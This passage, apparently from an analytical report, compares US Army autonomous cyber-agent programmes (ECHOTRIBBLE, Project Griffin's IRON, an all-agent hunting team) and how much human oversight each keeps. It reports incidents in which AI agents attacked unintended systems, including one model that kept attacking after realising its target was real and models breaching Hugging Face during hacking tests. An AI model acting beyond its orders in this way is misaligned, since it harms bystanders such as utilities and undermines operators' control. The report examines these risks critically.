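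Stanciuc (2026), in *US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE*, found many of the programme's details on the public website of the Cyber Fusion Innovation Center, which runs the effort with ARCYBER's technology centre. The website includes the requirement that the tool "must operate with minimal human oversight". The Intercept's documents therefore matter most for what they add about the programme's offensive purpose.

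The two centres held an event for companies and government organisations in Augusta, Georgia, on 24 June, less than two months after the exercise on defence. People from 29 organisations, including Amazon Web Services, attended, though a company that attended did not necessarily bid. Companies later submitted 65 white papers, and five companies gave presentations in early October. The organisers chose one of the five on 8 October, four days before Eubank's speech. They have not named the company, and the contract was still to come.

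Slides from the June event gave a date of around 23 November for a prototype, about six months after the start of work. That date no longer makes sense because the organisers did not choose a company until October. If the work still takes six months, the prototype will be ready in April 2027 at the earliest.

ARCYBER did not answer The Intercept's questions, including one about how it would prevent accidental damage, according to Bot Mutiny's *Army Cyber Command Plans ECHOTRIBBLE Autonomous AI Agents to "Neutralize" Targets* (2026), a summary of The Intercept's report. The documents apparently give the Army some control in advance, since it could set initial conditions for what the agents attack and where.

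The experts who spoke to The Intercept had different objections. David Krueger, a professor of machine learning at the University of Montreal, called it "incredibly dangerous" to give autonomous systems such a mandate, because AI systems have already knowingly attacked the wrong targets. Krueger founded an organisation that campaigns for a moratorium on AI development, so he would probably object to many less ambitious projects too. But the incidents did happen, and in one of Anthropic's three cases, a model continued its attack after realising the target was not part of a test.

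Hyrum Anderson, who heads the AI security company Abundant, was more concerned about bystanders. He asked whether an agent that hits its target might also take down an American water utility that the adversary was using. He pointed out that many small businesses, law firms and operators of critical infrastructure have no cybersecurity staff. His objection would hold even if the agent always understood its orders, because the harm comes from how it carries them out.

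William Marcellino, who studies military AI at the research organisation RAND Corporation, said that publicly available AI lacks the knowledge of the world that soldiers use to recognise when an action is a bad idea. If the software around an agent is badly designed, the agent might pursue its goal in ways its operators never intended. The newest model in Anthropic's incidents stopped when it encountered a real target, but one case is not enough to rely on in an attack.

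Bot Mutiny repeats The Intercept's statement that in several recent incidents, including the Hugging Face breach, agents attacked systems without any command to attack. But OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face while taking hacking tests. That makes the breach a closer precedent for ECHOTRIBBLE, whose agents would have orders to attack one target and might attack another.

### The three projects side by side

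| | All-agent Cyber Protection Team | Project Griffin | ECHOTRIBBLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Do the work of a human team that hunts for intruders | Respond quickly to attacks on the Army's networks | Mainly find and disable targets on adversaries' networks |
| Builder | Task Force Lexington, inside ARCYBER | Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology | One company, not named |
| AI models | Not named, but not commercial frontier models | Not announced | Not announced |
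| Freedom to act | A human in the loop for all work in October 2026 | Automatic responses within thresholds that people set, at least as an aim | "Minimal human oversight", as a requirement |
| Stage in October 2026 | Agents in a sandbox, and probably some supervised work on the Army's network | Companies chosen for a pilot | Bid chosen, contract to follow |

A hunting agent has to decide where to look and what the evidence means, and its investigation may take days. IRON would respond to an alert by choosing from seven kinds of command. It would have more freedom to act than the hunting agents have now, but far fewer actions to choose from.

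No report mentions a plan to connect the two systems, but ARCYBER might eventually do so. If a hunting agent flagged a server, its report could go to IRON as another source of data, and IRON could block the server's connections within seconds. Each system might follow its own rules, yet no person would have checked the evidence before the block took effect. ARCYBER would therefore need to apply its approval rules to the whole process.

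### How willing the Army is to let agents act alone

The agents ARCYBER was already running had the least freedom of the three. Eubank told the October conference that people were still deciding, "daily and weekly", what to let the agents do on their own, according to Ceder. He had been firmer in August, saying "We have not turned any agents loose to assume risk on their own behalf", according to DefenseScoop. The wording for ECHOTRIBBLE, which did not yet have a contract, was the most permissive.

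It is easy to ask for autonomy in a requirements document, so the Army may back away from ECHOTRIBBLE's wording once a commander has to answer for a real attack. But it may also mean what it wrote and accept less supervision where waiting for a person would make the agents too slow to be useful. Griffin should provide the earliest evidence. If its pilot lets IRON send even temporary blocks without approval, that will show the Army is willing to let agents change its networks on their own.

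Pugh said in August that Griffin's agents would respond "in conjunction with a human operator, or perhaps in the future even autonomously", and he acknowledged "different levels of policy and legal questions". Neither AFCEA nor Lawrence reports which questions he meant.

Some are easy to guess. A Cyber Protection Team needs the network owner's agreement before it removes an intruder, so for IRON to block an address overnight, the owner would have to agree beforehand to actions that nobody can list in full. ECHOTRIBBLE raises harder questions. The law of armed conflict requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilian ones, and in the case of Anderson's water utility, an agent might have to do so without human supervision. If people had set only the initial conditions, it would also be unclear who had decided on that particular attack.

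The Army has mostly discussed missing rules as an obstacle. Its account of the April exercise says policy gaps "may impede" the adoption of AI, whereas Dotterrer and colleagues, who work for the Army, see underdeveloped governance as part of a "control deficit". Both descriptions could apply to the same missing rule. Without a policy on automatic blocking, for example, a cautious commander may refuse to use IRON and a bold one may use it too freely.

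The White House is pushing for faster adoption. In its cyber strategy of 6 March 2026, it promises to adopt agentic AI in ways that "securely scale network defense and disruption". Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* interprets this as covering offensive operations as well as defence. Pugh used almost the same words in October to announce the companies chosen for Griffin, although the commands in the solicitation are defensive. Neither he nor Eubank has said publicly what test result or legal decision would allow an agent to act without approval.
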